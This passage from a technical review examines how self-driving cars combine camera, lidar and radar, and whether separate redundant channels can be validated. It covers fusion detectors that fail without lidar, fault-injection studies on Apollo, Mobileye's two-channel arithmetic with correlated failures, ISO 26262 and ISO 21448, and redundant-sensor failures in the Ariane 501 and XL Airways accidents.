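A single version then fails on about 11 frames in a thousand. A majority vote among three versions fails on 1.3 frames in a thousand, of which 1.0 is due to bad fused data. Adding two more versions would remove nearly all of the other 0.3 but would not reduce the failures caused by bad fused data.

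### When one sensor drops out

Many fused detectors cannot work without their lidar, even though they also have cameras. Zhang and colleagues removed either the lidar data or all six camera images and measured mean average precision again.

| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar lost | All cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D, cameras only | 34.3 | unaffected | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint, lidar only | 56.3 | 0.0 | unaffected |
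| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| UniTR | 70.2 | 0.1 | 62.4 |
| BEVFusion, trained with random sensor dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

The study's seven fused detectors with no special protection against sensor loss all scored 0.0 or 0.1 without lidar, even though their camera images were intact. DETR3D scores 34.3 on the same images. Losing the cameras lowered the fused detectors' scores much less.

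One reason is that lidar gives accurate positions in nearly every training example, so the network has little need to learn to find objects from images alone. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) points to a similar dependence in the detector TransFusion, which uses lidar features to propose where objects might be and treats images only as auxiliary input.

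Image features may also need lidar to reach the right grid cells. Zhang and colleagues built Grace-BEV, which has two routes for placing image features on the grid. One uses lidar to judge distances and the other uses only the images. When they removed the lidar data, the detector scored 0.0 with all image features sent through the lidar-guided route and 31.6 with the image-only route, using the same images and trained network.

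### Training for a missing sensor

A common remedy is to blank out one sensor at random during training. Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar from a quarter of the training examples and the cameras from another quarter. Making only this change to BEVFusion raised its score without lidar from 0.0 to 12.1. But it lowered the score with both sensors from 66.9 to 56.1, and the score without cameras from 56.2 to 44.1.

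Grace-BEV combines random dropout with training in stages. The researchers first train the image-only route to work without lidar. They then freeze the networks that extract features and train only the parts that combine their outputs. Finally, they train everything together at a low learning rate. Without lidar, the trained model scores 32.8, almost the same as the 32.6 of the camera-only detector from the first stage. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the score fell to 2.1 without lidar and 23.4 with both sensors.

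Grace-BEV also has a small network that takes a summary of the lidar features and sets the weight of each route. The weight on the lidar-guided route averages 0.81 with intact data and about 0.49 without lidar. It is unclear how much this network contributes. Without lidar, its input should be the same in every frame, so its output should always be about 0.49. Yet fixing the weight at 0.5 gave a score of only 24.1, compared with 32.8 when the network set it.

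Training for one kind of loss does not protect against another. When training included missing cameras but never missing lidar, Grace-BEV scored only 5.2 without lidar. When it included missing lidar but never missing cameras, the score without cameras fell from 63.6 to 34.8. *SARFusion* (2026) similarly criticizes many robust designs for concentrating on predefined corruptions or the loss of a whole sensor. A network that can handle a blank image may still fail on a sharp image from the wrong moment.

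Random dropout does not necessarily reduce accuracy. CMT, which also trains with missing sensors, scores close to 70 with both sensors and 37.8 without lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector, trained with a dropout probability of 0.15, keeps 85 per cent of its mean average precision without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. An average over all objects cannot establish the paper's claim that this preserves essential safety margins, because a detector that loses a third of its score may be missing mostly distant parked cars or mostly pedestrians.

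Other systems assess their sensors during driving. *SARFusion* selects camera, lidar or fused features for each possible object. *Perception Beyond the Visible* describes a system that gives less weight to image features it estimates to be unreliable. The system lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, compared with about 5 for a strong competitor.

*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a way to repair the grid after fusion. A developer can add this repair to an existing detector, but the reported gains are small, at 1.2 per cent when cameras drop out and 4.4 per cent in low light. A likely reason is that the repair can use only the fused grid.

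### Faults in both sensors at once

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of faults. It tested six fused detectors, and four networks that map lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings, on nuScenes data with 16 types of corruption. Ten are single conditions, such as fog, lost camera frames or a misaligned sensor. The other six combine a camera fault with a lidar fault. Each type has three levels of severity.

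For each type, the resilience score is the average accuracy over the three levels divided by the accuracy on intact data. Averaged over all 16 types, the detectors kept 55 to 67 per cent of their accuracy, and the mapping networks kept 50 to 56 per cent. CMT was the most resilient detector and BEVFusion the least. CMT may be more resilient because it was trained with missing sensors, but it also uses larger images and a different image network.

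A network with a low resilience score can still perform better under corruption than a more resilient one. The mapping network HIMap lost the largest share of its accuracy, about half, but it was the most accurate to begin with. Its average score under corruption works out at about 37, compared with 35 for MapTR, the most resilient of the four networks.

The detectors performed well when several cameras failed or when the lidar lost many of its echoes, but their accuracy fell substantially when both happened together. This would be expected if each sensor had been compensating for the other. Tests with one fault at a time therefore make fusion look safer than it is. The researchers chose the combinations of faults themselves, so the results do not show how often two such faults coincide on the road.

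Some faults did little damage until they became severe. In the timing test, data froze with a probability of 20, 40 or 60 per cent. The detectors' performance was stable at 20 and 40 per cent but dropped sharply at 60, and fog had a similar effect. A carmaker that tested only moderate faults would miss the drop. Snow was the worst condition for the mapping networks, whose scores fell from 62–74 to 19–24.

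### Sensor faults in a complete driving system

Accuracy scores don't show whether a car would crash. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo uses late fusion, in which separate networks process the camera and lidar data before the system combines their results.

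The researchers modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults and injected each into 100 simulated traffic scenarios. They repeated the experiment ten times. A search program adjusted the details of each fault, such as the size and angle of raindrops, to find settings that made the car drive dangerously. A violation could be a collision, obstructing other traffic, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. The researchers counted a violation only if the car drove the same scenario without any violation when its sensors were intact.

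The table compares similar faults in the two sensors. The figures are average numbers of violations per run of 100 scenarios.

| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of position | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted out of position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 (includes mud and mist) |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo also tolerated camera faults from mist, dust, internal dirt and changes in brightness, with fewer than two violations for each. Faults that destroyed the outlines of objects were more dangerous. A broken lens caused 34.2 violations, colour noise 33.3, a covered lens 25.8 and blur 25. Even the mildest lidar fault, noise from its internal circuits, caused 51 violations.

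The search deliberately looked for harmful settings, so these numbers do not estimate the chance that a faulty sensor causes a violation. Random settings produced significantly fewer violations. Comparing the faults is more informative, and suggests that lidar in Apollo can make up for many camera faults, while the camera can rarely make up for a lidar fault.

Apollo's tolerance for a misaligned camera may not extend to other fusion designs. Apollo takes obstacle positions mainly from lidar, so a slightly rotated camera does little harm. In a detector that combines features on a grid, the same misalignment would put image features in the wrong cells.

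Lidar's help did not extend to traffic lights, because lidar cannot detect their colour. A shift in the camera's white balance caused 9.4 violations. A reddish tint made Apollo classify green lights as red and stop at the junction, while a yellowish tint made it classify yellow lights as green and drive through.

Circuit noise and lost laser beams caused fewer violations than the other lidar faults. Tian and colleagues suggest that Apollo can adapt to a lidar that ages slowly by relying more on other sensors. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because they injected the faults into individual scenarios instead of letting them develop over months. A simpler explanation is that these faults leave many lidar points correct.

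The researchers also combined faults that share a physical cause. Strong light, such as a car's headlights, can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same moment, which is a common-cause failure. Combining these two faults made violations significantly more frequent.

To check the simulations, the team reproduced some of the dangerous cases with a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. For strong light on both sensors, 92 per cent of the simulated violations also occurred in reality. The share was about 80 per cent for a turned or shifted lidar and about 60 per cent for a covered or dirty camera lens. The team selected only cases that had already gone wrong in simulation, so these percentages indicate how realistic the simulations were, not how often such a car fails.

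### Faults that leave each sensor looking healthy

Fusion copes best when one sensor is clearly bad and the other is good. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* explains why this often isn't the case. It sorts faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults, which are combinations of faults that interact. Fusion methods often assume that sensors degrade independently and that their measurements agree. According to the paper, these assumptions are reasonable for an isolated environmental problem, such as sunlight blinding a camera while the radar keeps working, but not for calibration, software or synergistic faults.

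Software faults corrupt or delay data before fusion. If a camera driver crashes and the system keeps receiving the last good frame, the image is sharp and well exposed but out of date. Calibration faults shift everything a sensor measures. Each sensor still appears healthy on its own, and only comparing them reveals the error.

Giving one sensor less weight can limit the damage from a calibration fault but cannot correct the shift. That fits the results in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, where the system that weights its sensors stayed 4.5 to 12.6 points ahead of its competitors as the calibration drifted.

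Combined faults are harder to recognise than single ones. If fog removes some lidar points while a calibration error shifts the rest, the result can resemble an ordinary cluttered scene, and a detector designed for single faults may classify it as normal.

The paper supports its argument with known fault mechanisms and altered examples of camera, lidar and radar data. It does not measure how often these faults occur or how much they harm a fused detector. The Apollo experiment supports part of the argument, since its most dangerous single fault was a rotated lidar, which still delivers a dense and orderly point cloud.

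The paper recommends checking time stamps and frame order for software faults, checking each sensor's health indicators for hardware faults, and comparing data between sensors for calibration faults. These comparisons require data from before fusion, because a monitor that receives only the fused grid cannot easily distinguish a smeared object that is two cars from one that is a single car in two places.

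### Attacks on fused perception

Two sensors seldom produce the same false object in the same place by accident, but an attacker may try to make them do so. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only seven that examined fused systems. In some of these seven, interfering with one sensor was enough to disrupt the fused result.

According to the review, the rules that reconcile conflicting sensor data are a new dependency and a possible point of failure. Researchers who find a weakness in one sensor often recommend adding fusion without testing whether the particular fusion method would detect the attack. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests, so the danger to vehicles in service is uncertain.

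Agreement between sensors is weaker protection against an attacker than against independent errors. In the pedestrian example, the calculation reached 80 per cent because it assumed that the camera and lidar err independently. An attacker who coordinated false evidence across both sensors would produce the same 80 per cent with nobody there, and every network after the fusion step would receive it.

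## Separate sensor channels and the case for validating them apart

A carmaker can avoid a shared fusion step by processing groups of sensors separately until each group has produced its own complete description of the road. Mobileye, the best-known advocate of this design, describes in *True Redundancy* a car with two channels, one that uses only cameras and one that uses only radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything that matters for driving and build a full model of the surroundings. According to Mobileye, the sensors in most other self-driving cars each contribute some elements to a single model.

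Mobileye ran two fleets of test vehicles, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras, to check that each channel could drive a car by itself (*Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy*, 2020). The finished car relies mainly on the camera channel and uses the radar-lidar channel as a backup.

The design still fuses radar and lidar data in a shared channel, so a timing or calibration fault there can spoil the whole channel. The camera channel has some redundancy of its own because it detects vehicles both by their appearance in a single image and by triangulation between several cameras, as Mobileye explains in its account of its safety methodology.

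Mobileye has added sensors since it first described the design. In *The Next Generation of Active Sensors for Autonomous Driving* (2021), it planned for cameras and radar all round the car but only one lidar, at the front, because a lidar cost about ten times as much as a radar. The ID. Buzz AD, a self-driving Volkswagen van with Mobileye's system, has 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*. Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the company also plans to run its own robotaxis in a US city from 2027.

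Mobileye claims two advantages for separate channels. If one fails, the car can continue on the other, whereas a car with fused sensors has to stop immediately. Developers can also validate each channel (show by testing that it is safe enough) with tens of thousands of hours of driving data instead of hundreds of millions. The 2020 article gave the larger figure as "millions".

### Driving on with one channel

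If mud covers the front cameras on a motorway, the camera channel reports that its view is blocked, and the radar-lidar channel takes over. Engineers call this arrangement "one out of two with diagnostics", and Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* describes it as the usual one for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

How far the car can go depends on what the remaining channel detects. Without working cameras, a car might reach the hard shoulder safely, but it can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so it should not cross a junction that has one.

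One channel is also much less safe than two. The usual argument for the design is based on each channel failing once in 10,000 hours, while a human driver has an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours. If every failure led to a crash, a car on one channel would be five times as dangerous as a human driver. Ten minutes on one channel would carry a crash risk of about one in 60,000. That may be acceptable for reaching a safe place to stop, but one channel is a poor choice for finishing a long journey.

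Mobileye's comparison with fusion is fair for detectors that find nothing without lidar, but less fair for those trained to work with a missing sensor, because they keep part of their accuracy and could also bring the car to a safe stop.

The car can switch channels only if it notices the failure. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a study of designs with several channels, simulated errors that occur even when no part is broken, such as a wrong prediction of what another vehicle will do. It found that collisions increased in the two-channel designs when an error affected both channels' models of the world. A third channel, although limited, clearly helped the car keep driving. Two channels were still enough in some tests. In one, the backup channel's braking made enough room for a merging vehicle.

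A backup sensor can also be weak where it is needed. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a golf cart whose lidar was meant to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the test hall, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance, and the engineers had to move the obstacle before the cart would brake for it.

### The arithmetic of validation

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) argues for the validation claim in detail. Jack Weast was an engineer at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, and he also led Mobileye's work on standards.

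Weast counts a missed object as a failure only if the miss could make the car break the rules of a safety model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Overlooking something 50 metres off the road breaks no rule, so it doesn't count. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which called for minimum safety requirements that every self-driving car must meet. For example, RSS calculates a minimum distance to the car ahead from both cars' speeds, the response time and the hardest braking one can reasonably expect.

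This makes sense for distant objects, but it gives the developer some control over what counts as a failure. In *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018), The Register objected to a related argument from the company, that developers should not have to prove safety by the number of miles driven. It feared that a high accident rate would then seem acceptable as long as the cars did not "cause" the accidents by their owners' definition.

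Weast puts the rate for human drivers at one injury accident every 50,000 hours. A car that was 20 times better would have one every million hours, but a fleet of a million such cars would still have one every hour. Weast therefore sets a target of one relevant failure in 10 million hours. No developer can test for that directly, so Weast sets each channel the easier target of one failure in 10,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

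Some of the supporting figures are wrong, though the errors do not affect the main calculation. Ten million hours at 30 miles an hour is 300 million miles, not 30 billion. One failure in 100 million hours is 2,000 times better than the human rate, not 10,000 times. Driving 100 million hours at two hours a day would take about 137,000 years, not 10,000.

Mobileye's estimates of validation time follow from the same targets. If a system fails once in T hours on average, the probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−t/T), which falls to 5 per cent when t is about 3T. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence therefore needs about three times the target in failure-free driving. A channel with a target of 10,000 hours needs 30,000, and a fused system with a target of 100 million needs 300 million. A hundred cars driving two hours a day would complete the shorter test in five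 months. The difference matters a great deal to developers because they have to repeat the test after a software update.

Weast's calculation also leaves out how long a failure lasts. The car is in danger only while the two channels' failures overlap. If each failure lasts d hours, overlaps begin at a rate of about 2 × (1/10,000)² × d per hour. Failures that last one second overlap once in 180 billion hours, which is far better than Weast's figure. Calibration faults that go unnoticed for 100 hours overlap once in 500,000 hours. Regular checks on each channel therefore improve safety more than a modest reduction in its failure rate, even if the channels are fully independent.

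### What a small correlation does

When the channels are not independent, the result changes much more. If each channel fails with a small probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, Gottschalk and colleagues show that

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

The table applies this formula to two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours.

| Correlation ρ | Share of one channel's failures that the other joins | Both fail once in |
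|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 million hours |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 50 million hours |
| 0.001 | 0.11% | 9 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 million hours |
| 0.1 | 10% | 100,000 hours |

With a correlation of 0.01, the pair of channels fails 100 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Most people would still call such channels independent, since the second works in 99 per cent of the first's failures. Meeting Weast's target of 10 million hours requires a correlation below about 0.0009.

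Gottschalk and colleagues measured their lowest average correlation between normally trained networks, 0.24, when the networks had separate views of handwritten digits. At that level, the pair would fail once in about 42,000 hours, slightly more often than Weast's human driver has an accident. The group warns that its results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically far more than two views of a digit do. The correlation between real channels could well be much lower, but nobody has published a measurement of it for Mobileye's two channels.

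A single kind of bad weather can correlate two channels' failures enough to matter. Suppose dense fog fills one hour in 1,000, and each channel fails in one foggy hour out of 20. Suppose also that fog causes half of each channel's failures, and the other half are spread over clear weather. Even if the channels fail independently within each kind of weather, both fail together once in about 400,000 hours, and the correlation is 0.025. Nearly all of these joint failures happen in fog. If the car recognises dense fog in time and doesn't drive in it, it loses a thousandth of its driving time, and joint failures become about a thousand times rarer, at one in 400 million hours.

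### Measuring a very small correlation

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images it would take to show directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers. On their most favourable assumptions, it would take 1.5 trillion. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent subsystems would reduce the number to about 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 between them it would be about 37 billion. With three subsystems and correlations of 0.01, it would still be about 5 billion.

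Validating the channels separately also requires proof that the correlation is that small. With N hours of data, an estimate of the correlation has a standard error of about 1/√N. To show that ρ is no larger than p, here 1/10,000, N has to be several times 10,000², or several hundred million hours. That is the same amount of testing that separate channels were supposed to avoid. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that, in general, proving sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

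A less demanding target requires less testing. Showing that the pair fails less than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a joint failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million hours takes 3 million. Both are far more than the 30,000 hours each channel needs by itself.

Recorded data from customers' cars could supply some of these hours. Mobileye says it tests its detectors offline on data from billions of miles of assisted driving. One billion miles at 30 miles an hour is about 33 million hours, roughly the number needed. But a recording can reveal a joint failure only if the car carried both sets of sensors, and most cars with driver assistance have no lidar.

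Developers could instead count milder errors, such as failing to detect a vehicle for a few frames. These are common enough to measure, but their correlation between sensors may differ from that of longer misses. A brief miss may come from noise in one sensor, while a long one is more likely to come from fog or an unusual object that causes both to fail.

Another possibility is to measure each channel in one difficult condition at a time, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. In the fog example, a few thousand foggy hours would be enough to reveal the problem, because both channels would fail together about once every 400 foggy hours. This is probably the most efficient method, but it can't account for conditions nobody thought to test.

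Gottschalk and colleagues suggest using simulated data and replacing human labels with labels from a stronger neural network. Automatic labels would greatly reduce the cost, but if the labelling network misses the same objects as the two channels, the test will not record those misses as failures.

How much of this is necessary depends on the target failure rate. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a failure rate no worse than that of human drivers and the elimination of "unreasonable risk". Showing that a system matches a rate of one injury accident in 50,000 hours takes about 150,000 hours of direct testing, which a large fleet can manage. Two channels with Weast's failure rates would meet this target even with a correlation of 0.2. The argument from independence becomes essential when the target is far above human performance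 or concerns deaths. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that human drivers cover at least 250 million kilometres, or 2.5 million hours, per fatal accident.

### Two channels against one fused system

Separate channels have to outperform a fused system, and fusion can find objects for which each sensor alone has only weak evidence. Suppose that each of two channels misses 3 per cent of relevant objects, while a fused system misses 0.5 per cent. If the car reacts whenever either channel reports an object, it misses only those that both channels miss:

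P(both miss) = 0.03² + ρ × 0.03 × 0.97

This is below 0.5 per cent if ρ is below about 0.14, which means the second channel may repeat at most one in six of the first channel's misses. The limit depends heavily on how good the fused system is.

| Misses of the fused system | Separate channels miss less if ρ is below | Largest share of one channel's misses that the other may repeat |
|---|---|---|
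| 1% | 0.31 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 0.14 | 17% |
| 0.2% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.09% | 0 | 3% |

These percentages are invented, but the limit on correlation is much less strict here than for validation. A correlation of 0.1 would invalidate Weast's calculation, but the separate channels would still outperform a fused system that misses 0.5 per cent. A developer can therefore have good reason to build separate channels even without being able to claim that their failure rates multiply. The developer can also feasibly show that the correlation is below 0.14, because at a rate of 3 per cent, misses are common enough to count.

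The comparison leaves out false alarms. If each channel triggers needless braking once in 1,000 hours, a car that brakes when either channel signals will do so needlessly about twice as often. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that Shashua pointed out at a 2025 trade show that the rate triples with three sensors. Weast considers false alarms uncomfortable but harmless if other drivers keep a safe distance, but also writes that human drivers often follow too closely to stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard.

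Requiring both channels to agree would remove most false alarms, but at a correlation of 0.14 the car would then miss about 5.5 per cent of objects.

### Mobileye's rule for disagreements

Since 2024, Mobileye has described a compromise that it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary system produces an answer, such as the course of the lane. The Guardian checks whether that answer is valid but does not produce its own. If the answer is valid, the car follows the Primary. Otherwise it follows the Fallback, which works out the lane separately.

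For a yes-or-no decision, this rule is the same as a majority vote among three systems. Mobileye gives the example of braking with the camera as Primary, the radar as Guardian and the lidar as Fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the lidar decides, and it must agree with one of them. The rule also works for decisions with many possible answers, where three systems might propose three different lanes and leave no majority. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2025* again presents the rule as a generalisation of majority voting.

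The rule gives a wrong result only if at least two systems err. This can happen in three ways: the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it, the Guardian correctly rejects the Primary but the Fallback is also wrong, or the Guardian rejects a correct Primary in favour of a wrong Fallback. If each system errs with probability ε and the errors are independent, the probability of a wrong result is at most about 3ε². Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz prove that the error is of this order in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, explicitly assuming independence.

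They give one failure in 1,000 hours as an example of ε. Three independent systems would then produce a wrong result about once in 330,000 hours. With a correlation of 0.01 between each pair, they would do so about once in 30,000 hours. The loss is still a factor of ten, though smaller than for Weast's two channels because each system fails more often to begin with.

In the braking example, radar and lidar vote separately, whereas the original design combined them in one channel. The car can therefore settle a disagreement, which it could not do with two equal channels. However, radar has to check the camera without lidar, and three pairs of channels can fail together instead of one pair.

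A majority vote also gives up some protection against missed objects in exchange for fewer false alarms. If three systems each miss 3 per cent of objects and the misses of each pair have a correlation of 0.14, the vote misses between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, depending on how often all three miss the same object. Two such systems miss 0.5 per cent if either can trigger braking on its own.

### What separate channels still share

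Mobileye states in an explanation of its safety methodology that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. Shashua compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The comparison works for software faults, since the phones have different operating systems, but less well for causes outside the phones, such as dropping both in water.

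Both channels are exposed to the same weather and the same rare objects. Heavy snow hides lane markings from cameras and causes many false echoes in lidar, though it affects radar less. An overturned lorry or a load of pipes on the road may be unfamiliar both to a network trained on images and to one trained on lidar points, because developers had few images or lidar scans of such objects to train on.

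Training labels are a less visible link between the channels. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a system that labels recordings automatically, using an expensive lidar and hindsight, because objects are easier to identify with data from later in the recording. They also describe a large "teacher" network that smaller networks are trained to imitate. According to Mobility Engineering, video, lidar and radar data from the ID. Buzz AD also contribute to such labels. If both channels learn from labels that omit some kind of object, both may miss it, and testing against the same labels would then hide the mistake.

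The channels may also rely on the same map. If roadworks have moved a lane since the last map update, both can err in the same direction. A fault in a shared power supply, computer housing or clock can stop both at once.

Finally, both channels lead to the same driving decisions. Mobileye checks each channel's picture of the road against RSS separately, but the two checks use the same assumptions. If the car ahead brakes harder than those assumptions allow, both checks can report a following distance as safe when it is too short.

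Some designers try to remove the link that training creates between channels. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a main path with several neural networks and a voter, plus a fallback path that uses simpler, non-AI algorithms and so shares no training data with the networks. The fallback will probably recognise fewer kinds of object, but detecting that something solid is in the way may be enough for braking.

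### What the safety standards ask for

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers can save a lot of work by splitting a D requirement between two elements that each meet it at a lower grade, for example B and B. They may do this only if the elements are sufficiently independent.

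To show this, developers do a dependent failure analysis. They look for single causes that could disable both elements, such as a common power supply, and for ways a failure of one could spread to the other. They must then remove or control each dependency. The analysis consists mainly of engineering arguments and does not produce a value for ρ. Splitting a requirement also leaves the standard's numerical targets for random hardware failures unchanged. A developer who has followed the standard has therefore looked for common causes systematically, but is not yet justified in multiplying two perception failure rates.

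A network that overlooks a pedestrian may not be malfunctioning in the sense of ISO 26262, because its hardware and software may all work as designed. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of hazard. It requires developers to search for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, that expose a weakness in the design. They must reduce the risk from the conditions they find and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

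The two standards cover different dependencies between channels. Dependent failure analysis should find a shared clock, and a search for triggering conditions should find fog. Both methods could miss training labels that omit the same object from both channels, unless the developers treat the production of training data as a possible common cause of failure.

### The case for fusion and for cameras alone

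Supporters of fusion can point out that fused detectors are more accurate on nuScenes and can detect faint objects that separate channels would each discard. Fusion can also produce a good detector from two mediocre sources, whereas separate channels each need a good detector of their own.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz reply that a network trained on all sensors at once may never learn to use the difficult ones. In their small mathematical example, simulated radar and lidar each give the right answer directly, with a small error probability ε. The simulated camera also contains the answer, but only as the product of three numbers, which a network takes much longer to learn. A network trained on all three soon learns to copy the radar and lidar. It is then right so often that it gets little training signal to learn from the camera.

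In their theorem, the combined network stays at an error of ε for about 1/ε times as long as it would take to train the camera part alone. Three separately trained networks with a majority vote quickly reach an error of order ε². The example is consistent with real fused detectors that find nothing without lidar. But it assumes independent errors, which favours voting. Developers can also keep fusion and avoid the problem by training the camera part first, as Grace-BEV's developers did.

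Supporters of camera-only driving object to adding other sensors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2021 that vision is much more precise than radar, so when the two disagree, it is better to improve vision than to fuse them. Cameras are also cheap, and a company that sells millions of cars with cameras can collect far more training data than one with a small fleet of lidar vehicles.

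The point about precision is reasonable if the second sensor is poor. An unreliable radar that can trigger braking adds many false alarms and catches few real misses. But disagreement between channels is the only sign of an error that the car can observe while driving, and a car with one channel doesn't have it. Darkness and glare affect all of that car's cameras together. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz add that more data may bring only slow progress, because each rare event accounts for a small part of the remaining risk.

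Mobileye itself sells a camera-only system, SuperVision, for hands-free driving under a person's supervision. The driver acts as the second channel, with separate eyes and very different training. Without the driver, that redundancy is lost, so experience with supervised cars provides little evidence of how often a camera-only car would fail on its own.

### Judging redundancy by the conditions it covers

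Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, propose checking each case separately, because counting channels or sensors does not show which failures a car can survive. For every driving condition and fault, their method lists the abilities the car must keep, such as detecting objects or measuring their speed. It then checks whether the remaining parts provide them, both overall and in each direction around the car.

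They tried the method on an imaginary car with eight sensors of three kinds (camera, lidar and radar) in six driving conditions, including night, rain and fog. The car passed every overall check but failed six of the directional ones. The worst case was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radar had failed. By their coefficients, one camera, one lidar and one radar together score 0.95 out of 1 in this case, but the camera and lidar alone score 0.45, so they are poor substitutes for the radar in fog.

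The result also depended on what the car had to do after a fault. When Ferreira and Fallahi required it only to stop safely after losing its cameras, lidars or radars, the same hardware passed. It would have needed more hardware to continue the journey. Mobileye's claim that a car can keep driving with one channel is therefore much more demanding than a claim that it can stop safely.

All the coefficients are invented, so the results illustrate the method but don't show which sensors a real car needs. The formula for combining sensors does not produce a probability. Ferreira and Fallahi state that common causes need separate modelling, so the method does not solve the problem of measuring correlation. It does reveal gaps that a general claim of redundancy would hide.

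## What vehicles and aircraft in service show

Aircraft and rockets have carried redundant sensors and computers for decades. After a crash, investigators can often work out what each unit measured, because flight recorders and telemetry keep the readings separate. None of the systems in the three accidents below used neural networks, but redundant units failed together in each accident.

| Accident | What was redundant | What the units had in common | How the units failed |
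|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501, 1996 | Two inertial units, each with its own sensors and computer | The software and the trajectory | Both shut down |
| XL Airways Germany 888T, 2008 | Three angle-of-attack sensors | The sensor design and a careless rinse | Two froze at almost the same angle |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Three airspeed probes, each with its own heating control and computer | The probe design and a cloud of ice crystals | They gave wrong speeds that differed |

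### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Two inertial reference units measured its orientation and motion. Each had its own gyroscopes, accelerometers and computer, and both ran the same software. One sent data to the main computer while the other ran on standby. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, states that both units failed at the same time.

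*ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the failure to an arithmetic error. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into an integer format too small to hold it. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the value small. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected only four, to limit the computer's workload, because they believed the other three could not grow too large. The calculation belonged to an alignment routine that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off.

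After the error, each unit shut down its own processor, as its specification required. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, but here the standby ran the same software on the same flight, so it had already shut down for the same reason. Lions points out that both units were still healthy and could have kept supplying their best estimates.

Separate sensors did not help, because both sets measured the same trajectory and any value above the limit caused the error. One perception network running on two cameras has a similar weakness.

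The software's good record on Ariane 4 was also misleading. Nobody tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory, and engineers replaced them with software models in simulations of the whole flight. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

### XL Airways Germany 888T

An Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wings stall and lose lift. The flight computers use the sensors to stop the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

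On 27 November 2008, a crew from XL Airways Germany flew an A320 from Perpignan in France to check its systems before the airline returned it to its owner. Workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft three days earlier without covering the sensors. David and Sartorius (2011), who worked for the BEA, the French agency that investigated the accident, report in *Hands across the sea* that water inside two of the sensors froze during the flight. Albright (2016) quotes BEA findings that these sensors stopped within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees.

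The computers compare the three sensors and discard a reading that differs too much from the other two. Here the two frozen sensors agreed, so the computers used their readings and discarded the third, which was correct. The crew received no warning that the sensors were blocked.

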